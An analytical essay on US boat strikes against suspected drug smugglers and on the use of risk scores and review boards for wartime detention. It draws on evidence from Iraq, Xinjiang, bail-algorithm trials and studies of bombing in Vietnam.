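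Relatives of two Trinidadians killed in a strike on a boat say in a lawsuit that the men were coming home from farm work in Venezuela. *Killing Spree*, by WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, found that some of the dead had nothing to do with drugs and that many others had agreed to crew a boat for modest pay because they were desperate. Relatives have reason to deny smuggling and the military has reason to allege it, but a Coast Guard search of the boats would at least have produced a record to compare with both accounts.

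The estimate counts empty boats, not unlawful killings. Carrying cocaine is a crime, but it doesn't by itself make someone a fighter or amount to taking a direct part in hostilities, so a crew with a full cargo could still be civilians. The administration's classified legal opinion reportedly avoids this problem by treating the drugs as the target. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports the opinion's argument that the cargo is a lawful military objective because it funds cartels that are in an armed conflict with the United States.

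Many lawyers reject the claim that there is an armed conflict, and most governments don't accept that earning revenue for an enemy is enough to make an object a military target. The argument also fits badly with the targeting criteria, because if the cargo makes the attack lawful, somebody should have to establish that there is a cargo. Southcom says every target meets the criteria in the legal opinion. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that a legal officer reviews each strike, as Briceño (2026) reports in *What to know about US military boat strikes*. The UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, Ben Saul, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes amount to murder as a crime against humanity. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether Southcom followed the six-phase targeting cycle.

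### Do the strikes stop more drugs?

The best practical argument for the strikes is that boarding catches so little cocaine. The Coast Guard removed only 4 per cent of the known cocaine flow on non-commercial vessels in fiscal 2024, down from 11 per cent in 2015, and missed its target in all ten years. Even that 4 per cent includes drugs that crews threw overboard or destroyed because of the Coast Guard's actions. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that cutters were not always available for drug patrols and that the Coast Guard had no plan for covering the gaps. Some cutters had gone to intercept migrants instead.

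The Coast Guard seized more than 500,000 pounds of cocaine in 2025, a record and well over three times its usual amount, according to The War Horse. If the total flow was about the same as in 2024, the Coast Guard still seized only around an eighth of it.

The strikes can't fill this gap by destroying boats one at a time. The Coast Guard stopped about 16 boats a month in the period covered by its letter, three times the rate of the strikes. The case for strikes therefore depends on deterrence, which is plausible in principle. A smuggler may accept a small chance of losing the cargo but not a similar chance of being killed.

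There is some evidence that the strikes deter smuggling. The Maritime Executive's *As Pentagon Lauds Drug-Boat Strikes, USCG Marks Drug-Bust Milestone* reports that the Pentagon said in February 2026 that some cartels had indefinitely suspended smuggling by small boat. In November 2025, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had said that smugglers were paying more for crews, boats and engines, and that cocaine prices in Central America and the Caribbean were rising. He attributed this to interceptions in general, so the Coast Guard's record seizures may have contributed as much as the strikes.

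A Coast Guard admiral gave a different account that month, saying "Business is good for us" in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Sees No Drop in Cocaine Boat Traffic* (2025). Most of the record load on the cutter *Stone* came from boats its crew had stopped after the strikes began.

The Lead Inspector General reports that seizures were 36 per cent lower in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier, although the Coast Guard said it had not changed its operations. Deterrence could explain the fall. So could fewer patrols, since about two cutters a day were at sea in the strike area by the spring, compared with five the previous summer. Or smugglers may have switched to moving cocaine overland or hiding it in shipping containers, as experts cited in the same report think they have.

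Seizures are a poor guide to the flow of drugs because they rise both when there is more cocaine to find and when the Coast Guard gets better at finding it. President Trump's claim that drugs arriving by sea were down 97 per cent relied on another agency's seizures, and Briceño rates it false. Donovan told senators in March that he could not point to any percentage drop in drugs reaching the United States or in American deaths, and he called the strikes "just one small part" of a wider campaign. According to Kaine, the DEA had confirmed by August that the operation had no effect on the flow.

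There is some evidence that the strikes changed how smugglers work, but none that they reduced the amount of cocaine arriving. The operation had cost about $821 million by the end of June, over two-thirds of what the Coast Guard spends on drug interception in an average year. Much of the operation's money paid for a large deployment of ships, many of which have since left.

Boarding also produces witnesses. Brian McNamara, a retired Coast Guard lawyer, told The War Horse that smugglers "were more valuable alive than they were dead", because low-level crews helped investigators work out what the cartels were doing. The Cipher Brief quotes Kaine making the same argument, that evidence from a captured crew often leads to the people in charge. A strike usually destroys that evidence. The United States may also lose tips from abroad, since Britain and Colombia have reportedly said they will stop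 sharing intelligence for the strikes.

This advantage has shrunk. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided it would rarely prosecute low-level smugglers, including those caught at sea, and the Coast Guard now usually sends them home. A crew that expects to go home has less reason to bargain with investigators. Someone who wants deterrence can also fairly object that the punishment for being caught has nearly vanished. The government could restore part of the advantage by prosecuting more crews. It could also question the others and copy their phones before releasing them, which would keep some of the intelligence without a trial.

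The policy also makes it harder to justify the strikes as a response to dangerous people. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* reports that one strike left two survivors, whom the United States later returned to Ecuador and Colombia. If it was safe to send them home afterwards, it is hard to see why the military could not have stopped their boat and questioned them first.

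## Can a machine judge who should be detained?

A board reviewing a prisoner's internment has to predict what the prisoner would do if freed, and it can't check the answer the way a sailor can search a boat for cocaine. American judges make a similar prediction when they decide on bail, and many of them now see a computed estimate of the risk. Lawyers have debated for several years whether armies should use such estimates too.

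### How a risk score works

Analysts build a risk score from records of people the authorities released in the past and what those people did next. They look for facts that are associated with later trouble, give each fact a weight, and check the result on records they haven't used yet. Somebody then has to choose the score above which a person counts as dangerous.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, is a simple example. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). A formula turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new offence, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to convert these into a recommendation.

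An army would need different inputs. Jelena Pejic, a former senior lawyer at the Red Cross, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that a military model might combine a person's past activity, associates and social media with intelligence reports.

Real threats are rare in most populations, which causes the same trouble here as with the smuggling boats. Suppose an army screens 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are real threats, with a test that is right 90 per cent of the time for threats and harmless people alike. It flags 90 of the 100 threats and 990 of the 9,900 harmless people:

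share of flags that are correct = 90 / (90 + 990) = 8 per cent

If the army interned all 1,080, it would hold eleven harmless people for every dangerous one, and ten threats would still be at large.

The same test would be more useful to a review board if soldiers had captured people with some care. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prisoners are threats. The test flags 180 of them and 80 harmless prisoners, so about seven flags in ten are correct. It clears the other 740 people, of whom only 20 are threats. In this example, the test is much more reliable for choosing whom to release than for choosing whom to hold. But the 90 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has published evidence that any test comes close to it in a war.

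### The outcomes nobody sees

A board can find out what prisoners do after release only by releasing them. Suppose it releases 300 of 1,000 prisoners, and 15 of those go back to fighting. If the board had released the other 700 too, any number of them, from none to all, might have done the same. So the share of the 1,000 who would have fought again could be anywhere from 1.5 per cent (15 people) to 71.5 per cent (715). A model trained on the 300 has data only on the kind of prisoner the board already thought safe.

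This may also make the people who decide harsher, because only their lenient mistakes come to light, as an article by the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, points out. For example, a colonel who releases a future bomber may read about the attack in the newspaper.

Imai and colleagues add a further difficulty, which is that detention can change what people do later. They sort defendants into four types by how each would behave under either decision. Adapted to internment, the types look like this:

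| Type | Fights if released now | Fights if released after longer detention |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score estimates only what a person would do if released. It is equally high for preventable cases, where detention would prevent harm, and hopeless ones, where a few more months of detention would only delay it. It also can't distinguish a prisoner who is safe either way from one whom detention would turn into an enemy. Imai and colleagues propose scores that also account for what the person would do if detained, but they don't build one.

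### How people did in Iraq

The best-known estimate of human error in wartime detention comes from the ICRC's *Report on the Treatment by the Coalition Forces of Prisoners of War* (2004). ICRC delegates made 29 visits to 14 places of internment in Iraq between March and November 2003. Some military intelligence officers they spoke to estimated that coalition forces had arrested 70 to 90 per cent of the prisoners by mistake.

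This was a guess by an unknown number of officers, and the report gives no method for it. The Southeast Missourian noted at the time that it was unclear what "mistake" meant. The word presumably covered a man whom soldiers seized in the wrong house, but it might also have covered a lookout against whom they had no usable evidence. The officers also had some reason to blame the combat units that made the arrests.

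The raids described in the report still make a high figure believable. Soldiers broke into houses after dark and sometimes took away every adult man they found, including the elderly and the sick. Iraqi police reportedly handed people over on false accusations. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces took more than 12,000 Iraqis into custody in the year or so after May 2003 and for most of that time did not give security detainees a proper review.

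If the estimate is right, between 10 and 30 per cent of the arrests were justified. That is dismal, though better than the 8 per cent of flags that were correct in the imaginary test above.

The reviews that followed did little to correct mistaken arrests. Jeffrey Azarva, who spent three months in Baghdad studying US detention, writes in an article for the Middle East Forum that until mid-2007, officials reviewed each prisoner's file within three months of capture and then every four to six months. In nine of ten reviews, the prisoner stayed in detention, and some were held for years without ever appearing before a panel. The number of prisoners grew from about 5,400 in June 2004 to a peak of nearly 26,000 in 2007.

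The camps also seem to have produced many prisoners of the backlash type. Some innocent men became radicalised while they were detained. Extremists ran whole compounds at Camp Bucca, the largest US prison in Iraq, where they punished those who disobeyed and taught their version of Islam. In June 2006, senior American commanders warned that the prisons were becoming "jihadist universities".

### The boards that met the prisoners

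Major General Douglas Stone, an Arabic-speaking Marine reservist and businessman, took over US detention in Iraq in spring 2007, shortly before riots involving up to 10,000 prisoners at Bucca. In a talk summarised by USIP, a peace institute funded by Congress, Stone argued that most prisoners had joined the insurgency for money or under pressure and that only a handful were irreconcilable. His command separated those few and offered the others schooling, paid work, family visits and discussions with Iraqi clerics.

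It also replaced the paper review with boards of three soldiers who questioned each prisoner in person. The boards heard evidence from the unit that made the arrest and from guards, teachers and counsellors. *Release of 49 juveniles puts number of detainees returned to society* (Hubbard, 2008) reports that prisoners could bring testimonials from friends and local officials, and that guards sometimes spoke on their behalf. Prisoners still had no lawyer, but they could learn why the coalition was holding them and what might get them released.

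Before release, a prisoner swore in front of an Iraqi judge to keep the peace, and a guarantor, often a tribal leader, accepted legal liability for the prisoner's conduct. This worked less well than the planners hoped, because local sheikhs found that vouching for people raised their standing and vouched for almost anyone. American commanders then turned to relatives, who they thought would be more careful. Knowing local people helped the command only if those people had a reason to be honest.

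Boards recommended release for roughly half of the prisoners, five times the earlier share. The coalition released just under 9,000 people in all of 2007 and more than 15,000 in the first nine months of 2008.

The recapture rates were the main evidence of success. In March 2008 Stone said that only 12 of more than 6,000 people released under the new process had returned to custody (Moore, 2008, *Commander Sees Positive Trends in Iraq Detention Operations*). *Inside the Detention Camps* (Brooks and Miller, 2009), by two colonels who had assessed the release policy for the command, gives the earlier rate. *Iraq Detention Centers Give Glimpse Into al-Qaida, General Says* (Gilmore, 2008) gives Stone's figure for all releases since 2004.

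| Period | Source | Released | Back in US custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | Brooks and Miller | Not given | 6 to 9% |
| September 2007 to March 2008 | Moore | Over 6,000 | 12 people (0.2%) |
| January to September 2008 | Middle East Forum | Over 15,000 | About 100 people (0.7%) |
| 2004 to June 2008 | Gilmore | About 50,000 | 6% |

### Does the reform deserve the credit?

Iraq became much less violent in the same months. The United States had sent five more combat brigades, and Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, which used to pay people $200 to $300 a month to plant roadside bombs. A man who had taken that money in 2006 might have come home in 2008 to find no one offering it. Stone himself gave much of the credit to the communities that took the prisoners back.

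There was also little time for recapture. If the coalition released people at a steady pace from January to September 2008, those released had been free for an average of four and a half months by the end of the period. A rate of 0.7 per cent over that time is a little under 2 per cent a year. This still looks much better than 6 to 9 per cent, but Brooks and Miller don't say over what period they measured the older rate. They thought it would take up to 18 months to see whether the improvement lasted.

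Major General Mark Hertling, who commanded US forces in northern Iraq, pointed out in June 2008 that the less dangerous prisoners had been released first, which would make the early recapture rate look better. But the old system released far fewer prisoners, presumably those it considered safest, and a larger share of them were recaptured. If nothing else had changed, releasing half instead of a tenth should have raised the recapture rate. So something did improve, whether the boards' judgement, conditions in the camps or conditions in the country. All three changed within months of one another, so the figures can't separate their effects. The command could have sent some cases to the old paper review for comparison, but there is no sign that it did.

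Recapture is also a crude measure of what released prisoners do. It misses fighters who avoid capture, and may miss those who die or end up in an Iraqi prison. It also counts an innocent man as a relapse if soldiers wrongly arrest him twice. And the recapture rate falls when American troops patrol less.

Figures from other American prisons show how much the recidivism rate depends on the definition. Fahey's *Predictors of Release from Guantánamo Bay and Detainee Recidivism* (2013) found that government reports put the share of released Guantánamo prisoners who returned to fighting at about 27 per cent, while press reports suggested nearly 9 per cent. *National Security Deserves Better* criticises the government for generally refusing to name the supposed recidivists, which meant outsiders couldn't check. For Afghanistan, Lawfare's *Detainee Recidivism in Afghanistan* quotes a Pentagon figure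 of 1.2 per cent.

On 19 August 2009, truck bombs at government ministries in Baghdad killed about 100 people. According to the Long War Journal's *US released Baghdad bombers*, both suicide bombers had left Camp Bucca a few months earlier. Since that January, an agreement with Iraq had required US forces to free prisoners they couldn't charge under Iraqi law, so a board may never have judged these two men safe. Even if one did, two men among more than 15,000 would barely change the recapture rate, which counts a mass murderer the same as a man caught with a hidden rifle.

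A commentary in War on the Rocks blamed a policy of releasing enemies too early and doing little to reintegrate them. Critics often mention Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who was held in Bucca and later led Islamic State, but American records show that he left US custody in 2004, well before Stone arrived.

It seems fair to say that the boards freed thousands of people whom the paper review would have kept, and that no large wave of violence by them followed. If many of them were harmless, freeing them mattered a great deal. In Brooks and Miller's rough estimates, resentment over detention usually created more insurgents than releases returned to the insurgency.

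It is less certain that the boards could tell who was dangerous. An American major who sat on one told the Long War Journal that prisoners denied everything, even one who had a wired artillery shell on his dining table. Some who were teachers or professors said that insurgents were poor, ignorant youths, unlike themselves. The major then asked them to describe the people who recruited such youths, and none of those the board suspected of being recruiters would answer. This was a clever test, and the board could not have done it by reading files alone. But the board kept the men it suspected in detention, so it never found out whether its suspicions were right.

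The lesson was not readily applied in Afghanistan. In early 2009 Stone studied US detention there and reportedly concluded that two-thirds of the prisoners at Bagram were innocent. Yet Common Dreams (2010) reports that by January 2010 new boards had reviewed 576 cases at Bagram and only 66 people had gone free.

### What the bail studies found

Bail decisions provide the best-measured comparison between people and risk scores. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the classic study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), trained an algorithm on data on several hundred thousand defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

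Kleinberg and colleagues got round the missing outcomes by comparing judges. New York assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct they knew, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. They then compared how many of the rest got into trouble. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges. In a citywide simulation, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42 per cent with no more missed dates. The researchers concluded that judges were responding to "noise" as if it were useful information.

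Nobody let that algorithm decide real cases. In practice, judges see a score and may ignore it. The trials of that arrangement have been disappointing.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the PSA's recommendation for a random half of defendants. Random selection made the two halves alike, so the researchers could work out whether the recommendation changed the judge's error rate, though they couldn't know the rate itself. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to 76 per cent, but the decisions were no more accurate. If the court had always followed the recommendation, it would have demanded bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. An open language model, Llama 3, was too harsh in the same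 way. That model is now far behind the best, and a newer one might do better.

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, the judges were harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release without bail, judges who didn't see the recommendation demanded cash bail in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for judges who saw it. Imai and colleagues find that whether this is an improvement depends on one's values. The more harm a person thinks cash bail does, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

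The Wisconsin judge held a hearing, while the Utah judges never met the defendant and worked from the charges, an officer's statement of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal history they looked up. Meeting people may make judges more lenient, and the evidence from the Iraqi boards also suggests this. But Wisconsin and Utah also differ in their laws and habits, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

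Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. The scores influenced sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the tool less over time. The expected gain in public safety never appeared, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that judges weighed more than the risk of a new offence. They may therefore have intended some of the "errors" as mercy.

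Some judges beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges that tried to find out why. The better ones seemed to pick out useful facts that the algorithm didn't have, whereas the worse ones jailed people for having an address in another state, which predicted very little. So extra information from a hearing helps only judges who can ignore the parts that predict little.

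### What carries over to war

Officers on a review board are probably as likely as judges to be swayed by an irrelevant detail, such as a prisoner's home village, and they have even more reason to fear releasing someone by mistake. An army could also use the trials' method, giving its boards scores for a random half of cases.

The data used to score defendants for bail mostly don't carry over to military detention. Deeks (2019), in *Detaining by algorithm*, warns of a "portability trap", in which a tool built for one society can mislead in another. Bail scores use convictions, which a court has tested, and arrests, for which police need some evidence. An army's record that a man is an insurgent may come from one informer. Brooks and Miller mention Iraqis who stole a house or land and then denounced the owner to the coalition.

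Bridgeman (2019) doubts that anyone could build a usable model during a war. The army would first need a large group of prisoners whom it already knew it had been right or wrong to arrest. Alliances also shift, so old warning signs point to the wrong people. In Iraq, for example, the coalition was relying by 2008 on armed neighbourhood groups that included many former insurgents, and a model trained on records from 2006 would probably have rated those men as threats.

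Unlike most bail defendants, prisoners in a war may also belong to an organisation that studies the review process and coaches its members. They could easily learn how to score well in a points system based on behaviour in the camp. Some American commanders opposed Stone's releases because they expected prisoners to feign moderation. Prisoners can deceive human boards in the same way.

### Xinjiang

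The largest known case of officials using machine-made lists to detain people took place outside any armed conflict. From about 2016, police in Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Muslim population, fed data from checkpoints, phones, home visits and electricity meters into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform flagged people for police to investigate.

In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the system. The grounds for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door and driving a car registered to someone else. Much of the system's analysis seemed to be simple if-then rules, so it is unclear how much of it was AI in the modern sense.

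A police bulletin leaked the same year and published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists covers one week in June 2017. The platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials confined about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placing 706 in criminal detention.

Officials chose what the system in Xinjiang looked for, and that choice was a bigger problem than the inaccurate prediction critics sometimes warn about. Many of the listed behaviours were lawful and harmless, so a system that detected every one of them perfectly would still have filled the camps with people who threatened nobody. The software let officials apply their choices to millions of people, at a speed that left little room for anyone to ask about an individual. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that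 the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China says the camps were vocational centres that prevented terrorism and that everyone had "graduated" by the end of 2019. The absence of attacks can't confirm that the camps prevented terrorism, because one would expect the same result if nearly all the detainees had been harmless.

### The lawyers' arguments

Deeks thinks armies are likely to adopt predictive tools and sets out the best case for them. If a model proves more reliable than officers, refusing to use it means holding more harmless people or freeing more dangerous ones. It will often recommend release. An army that builds one also has to state how many wrongful detentions it will accept, which it can otherwise avoid doing. Deeks raises the possibility of releasing everyone with a low score unless an official makes a compelling case against it. That would counter the tendency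 towards harshness, and based on the arithmetic above, low scores appear to be the most reliable.

The main legal objection is that the law allows internment only for what an individual has done or threatens to do, while a score is based on what similar people did. Deeks replies that experienced judges also generalise from earlier defendants, even if they say they consider only the person before them. This is true, but a board can at least give a detainee a reason he can answer, such as his fingerprints on a bomb, instead of telling him that men like him tend to be dangerous.

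Hackett and Comninos (2025), two Red Cross officials, are mainly concerned that an opaque model could keep internees from challenging their detention. Internees have a right to challenge the decision and need to know the grounds for it. But the officers may not understand why the model recommended detention, and they may also withhold the intelligence behind it as secret. Hackett and Comninos call this a "double black-box". The objection is much weaker against a simple points score like the PSA, whose nine inputs are printed on a sheet of paper, though the intelligence could still be kept secret. McGregor (2019) notes that predictive tools increasingly face challenges under human rights law even in civilian use.

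Bridgeman argues that an army that relies on a model with a high error rate can hardly claim to have the imperative reasons of security that the Fourth Geneva Convention requires for detention. By the same standard, the arrests of 2003 were indefensible, so the objection applies to any careless method and doesn't show that a model would be worse than the people it advised.

### What armies use now

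Pejic finds no publicly confirmed case of an army letting an algorithm decide whom to detain, and hardly any public record of AI in wartime detention apart from biometrics, which identify people by their fingerprints, eyes or faces. Coalition forces in Afghanistan collected biometric data on almost nine million people, and the US military enrolled about two million in Iraq. Israel has used facial recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories to identify suspects for arrest.

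A biometric match gives evidence about the past, such as whether a man handled a particular bomb. It can also clear someone who shares a name with a wanted fighter. But searching large databases brings back the problem of rare threats. If a system wrongly matches one pair of fingerprints in a million (an invented rate), a search through nine million people will produce about nine false matches. Others may also use the data after the army that gathered it has gone. After 2021, the Taliban reportedly used captured American devices to find and detain former members of the Afghan security forces.

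Current language models could help review boards without predicting anything. They could read every file in a camp, in Arabic as well as English, and list the prisoners whose review was overdue or whose detention depended on a single informer. An officer could check each item on the list against the file.

For predictive tools, Hackett and Comninos recommend "shadow" testing, in which the software runs during real operations but no one who decides sees its output. This protects prisoners from an untried system, but it doesn't recover the missing outcomes, because the testers will learn only about the people the boards release. An army that assigned cases to its boards at random could go further by comparing strict boards with lenient ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges. It would still need a better way to learn what released prisoners do than waiting to see whether it recaptures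 them.

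## How does the way force is used affect local support?

Brooks and Miller thought that resentment over detention in Iraq created more insurgents than releases returned to the fight. The counterinsurgency manual of 2006 relied on a broader version of the same idea, in which a force that treats people badly ends up knowing less and making more mistakes. The full argument has four steps:

1. Harm or unfair treatment makes people less willing to accept the force.
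2. People who don't accept the force stop giving it information.
3. With less information, the force finds fewer of its real enemies.
4. It then acts on weaker evidence, so more of the people it kills or detains are harmless, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint kills a man's brother by mistake. A month later the man sees strangers burying a bomb and tells nobody. The bomb hits a patrol, and because the unit doesn't know who laid it, soldiers raid ten houses instead of one.

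The argument could fail at any step. Frightened people may cooperate more, and a force with drones and phone intercepts may not need their help. Researchers have measured attitudes, tips and, most often, insurgent attacks after harm. Nobody seems to have directly measured the fourth step, whether a force that loses tips goes on to hit more of the wrong people.

### The hamlet scores in Vietnam

American officials in the 1960s had reasons to think bombing would work against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences more severe. One leaflet dropped on South Vietnamese villages showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Sceptics replied that villagers could not evict armed men and would blame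 whoever dropped the bombs.

Testing who was right is hard because planners tend to bomb places where the insurgency is already growing. Bombed villages would look worse afterwards even if the bombs had helped. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem by using rounding errors in a computer program.

The program was part of the Hamlet Evaluation System. From July 1969, American district advisers and their staff answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure):

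1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic it first treated all five grades as equally likely. It then adjusted those chances after every answer using Bayes' rule, which raises the chance of a grade if hamlets of that grade would often give that answer.
2. It converted the chances into a number:

   topic score = 5*P*(A) + 4*P*(B) + 3*P*(C) + 2*P*(D) + 1*P*(E)

3. It rounded that number to the nearest whole.
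4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade for the hamlet was left.

If the program gave a hamlet a 60 per cent chance of being an A on a topic, 30 per cent of being a B and 10 per cent of being a C, the topic score was 4.5, which rounded up to 5. With chances of 59, 31 and 10 per cent, the score was 4.49 and rounded down to 4. A difference that small could lower the hamlet's final grade from A to B.

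This was a fixed formula that, unlike modern AI, didn't learn from results. Its weights were also partly arbitrary. The designers had surveyed field officers on how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet. The replies varied widely, so the designers dropped the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Planners saw only the final grade. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from the original weights and surviving computer tapes. They could then compare hamlets just below a cut-off with nearly identical hamlets just above it.

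People still chose the targets, and they considered the grade alongside the positions of friendly troops, enemy movements and the aims of the regional command. Even so, being just below a cut-off raised the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near populated areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter. The average share was 28 per cent. Planners once had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft to a target, but as the air war grew, the military shortened the procedure so that it could assign more aircraft.

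Several checks support the comparison. Hamlets on either side of a cut-off had similar levels of bombing and insurgent attacks beforehand. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners, and hamlets just below the cut-offs were no more likely to come under fire. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grades directly affected where troops or aid teams went.

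They estimated the effect of bombing by dividing one gap by another:

effect of bombing = difference in the outcome across the cut-off / difference in bombing across the cut-off

The table gives the results for a hamlet that went from no bombing to the average amount, which was fire in 26 per cent of months over the whole period.

| Outcome | Average level | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
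| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
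| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. For guerrilla squads, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates for attacks and civic groups are statistically weaker than the others. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size, because nearly all the measures of security and government worsened, and military records and opinion surveys show a similar pattern.

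The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so units moving in from elsewhere can't fully explain the increase. Nearby villages didn't become safer either, though they should have if seeing a neighbouring village bombed had frightened people away from the insurgents. Bombing also drove fewer people into the cities than some strategists had hoped.

Bombing also caused more bombing, because it made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade in the next quarter and made another strike more likely. A hamlet that once fell just below a cut-off received more fire, by 4.4 percentage points on average, from then until the Americans withdrew. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the whole cycle, though the study doesn't show that lost information drove it. Dell and Querubin think grievances mattered more than lost livelihoods, because the economic effects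 were weaker and came later, but their economic data were too poor to rule livelihoods out.

The results apply best to strikes based on little intelligence. If planners knew that a senior commander was in a hamlet, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so such strikes don't affect the estimates. The weapons were also inaccurate by modern standards. Half the bombs from one common aircraft, the F-105, could be expected to land more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target. A modern bomb that hits the right house should kill fewer neighbours and might cause less anger.

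The study measures the effects of bombing but doesn't compare an algorithm's choice of targets with a person's. A colonel choosing hamlets from memory might have done as much damage. The cycle could also have happened without a computer, since an officer who read that a hamlet was getting worse might well have sent more aircraft. To compare the two, the military would have had to give planners the grades for a random half of hamlets and see which half fared better.

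### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting on the ground. Until March 1970 the US Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Army relied on firepower and on raids to find and destroy the enemy. Much of its artillery fire had no specific target and was meant to keep the insurgents uneasy. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local militias, used less firepower near the people they were protecting, and built schools and clinics.

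Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Hamlets on the Marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to be attacked. The activity of the Viet Cong's political branch did not clearly differ between the two sides. In opinion surveys, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial.

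This evidence is weaker than the bombing results. Rounding errors moved thousands of hamlets above or below a cut-off more or less by chance, whereas here there was one boundary, which followed older provincial borders. The Marines' side already had more roads and possibly more colonial military posts. Officer rotation also differed, as an Army officer usually spent six months of a tour in combat, while a Marine officer could spend the whole year in combat and get to know the district better. Only 13 hamlets near the boundary had taken part in the opinion surveys, so to compare attitudes the researchers had to use places up to 100 kilometres from it.

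The sizes of the estimated differences are also hard to take literally. Armed Viet Cong were present in only 32 per cent of cases across the whole sample, so a gap of 56 percentage points would mean that nearly all of those cases were on the Army's side of the boundary.

Even if the Marines' methods caused the difference, nobody can say which part of them worked. It may have been the restraint, the aid, or having soldiers in the village every night. Aid alone seems a doubtful explanation. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) ran a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar, Afghanistan, and found that job training alone did little to change which side they supported, though Afghan youths in the 2010s may differ from Vietnamese farmers in the 1960s. The Vietnam comparison also can't show whether the Marines did better than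 no intervention.

### Tips and attacks in Iraq

The Iraq war allows a closer look at the second step because the military counted the tips it received. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) uses declassified weekly figures for 13 provinces from June 2007 to July 2008. A province produced about 0.64 fewer tips in the week after each additional civilian casualty caused by Coalition forces, and 0.2 to 0.24 more after each one caused by insurgents.

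These changes are small, because an average province produced roughly 20 tips a week. But a single tip sometimes led to the capture of a large weapons store or a prominent insurgent. The Coalition result is less certain than the insurgent one because it is statistically significant only in models that weight the provinces. People may also have begun telling the insurgents more, but nobody has comparable figures for those tips.

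The researchers had to assume that week-to-week changes in civilian casualties were largely accidental. This is fairly plausible for people caught in crossfire, because whether a ricochet hits somebody depends on where that person happens to be standing. The researchers also allowed for how much fighting was going on.

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, made the same assumption to study what happened to attacks. They combined nearly 169,000 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces with records of civilian deaths in Iraq's 104 districts, week by week from 2004 to 2009. In one analysis, they matched weeks with similar recent histories of violence. Each civilian killed by the Coalition was followed by 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the next week. A typical incident killed two civilians and an average district had about 277,000 people:

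extra attacks = 0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9

So about one extra attack followed each incident. But in Condra and Shapiro's main regression, each death adds only 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people, an effect about sixty times smaller. At that rate, it would take about 67 incidents to produce one extra attack. They acknowledge that the two methods don't match exactly, though the gap is large. Both methods show an increase in attacks, but the commonly quoted figure of one attack per incident depends heavily on the method.

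Killings by insurgents had the opposite effect in the main regression, where fewer attacks followed them, but the matched comparison gives only a weak result for insurgent killings. The paper is inconsistent about where people reacted to Coalition killings. Its abstract reports no reaction in areas of mixed religion and ethnicity, but its results show one.

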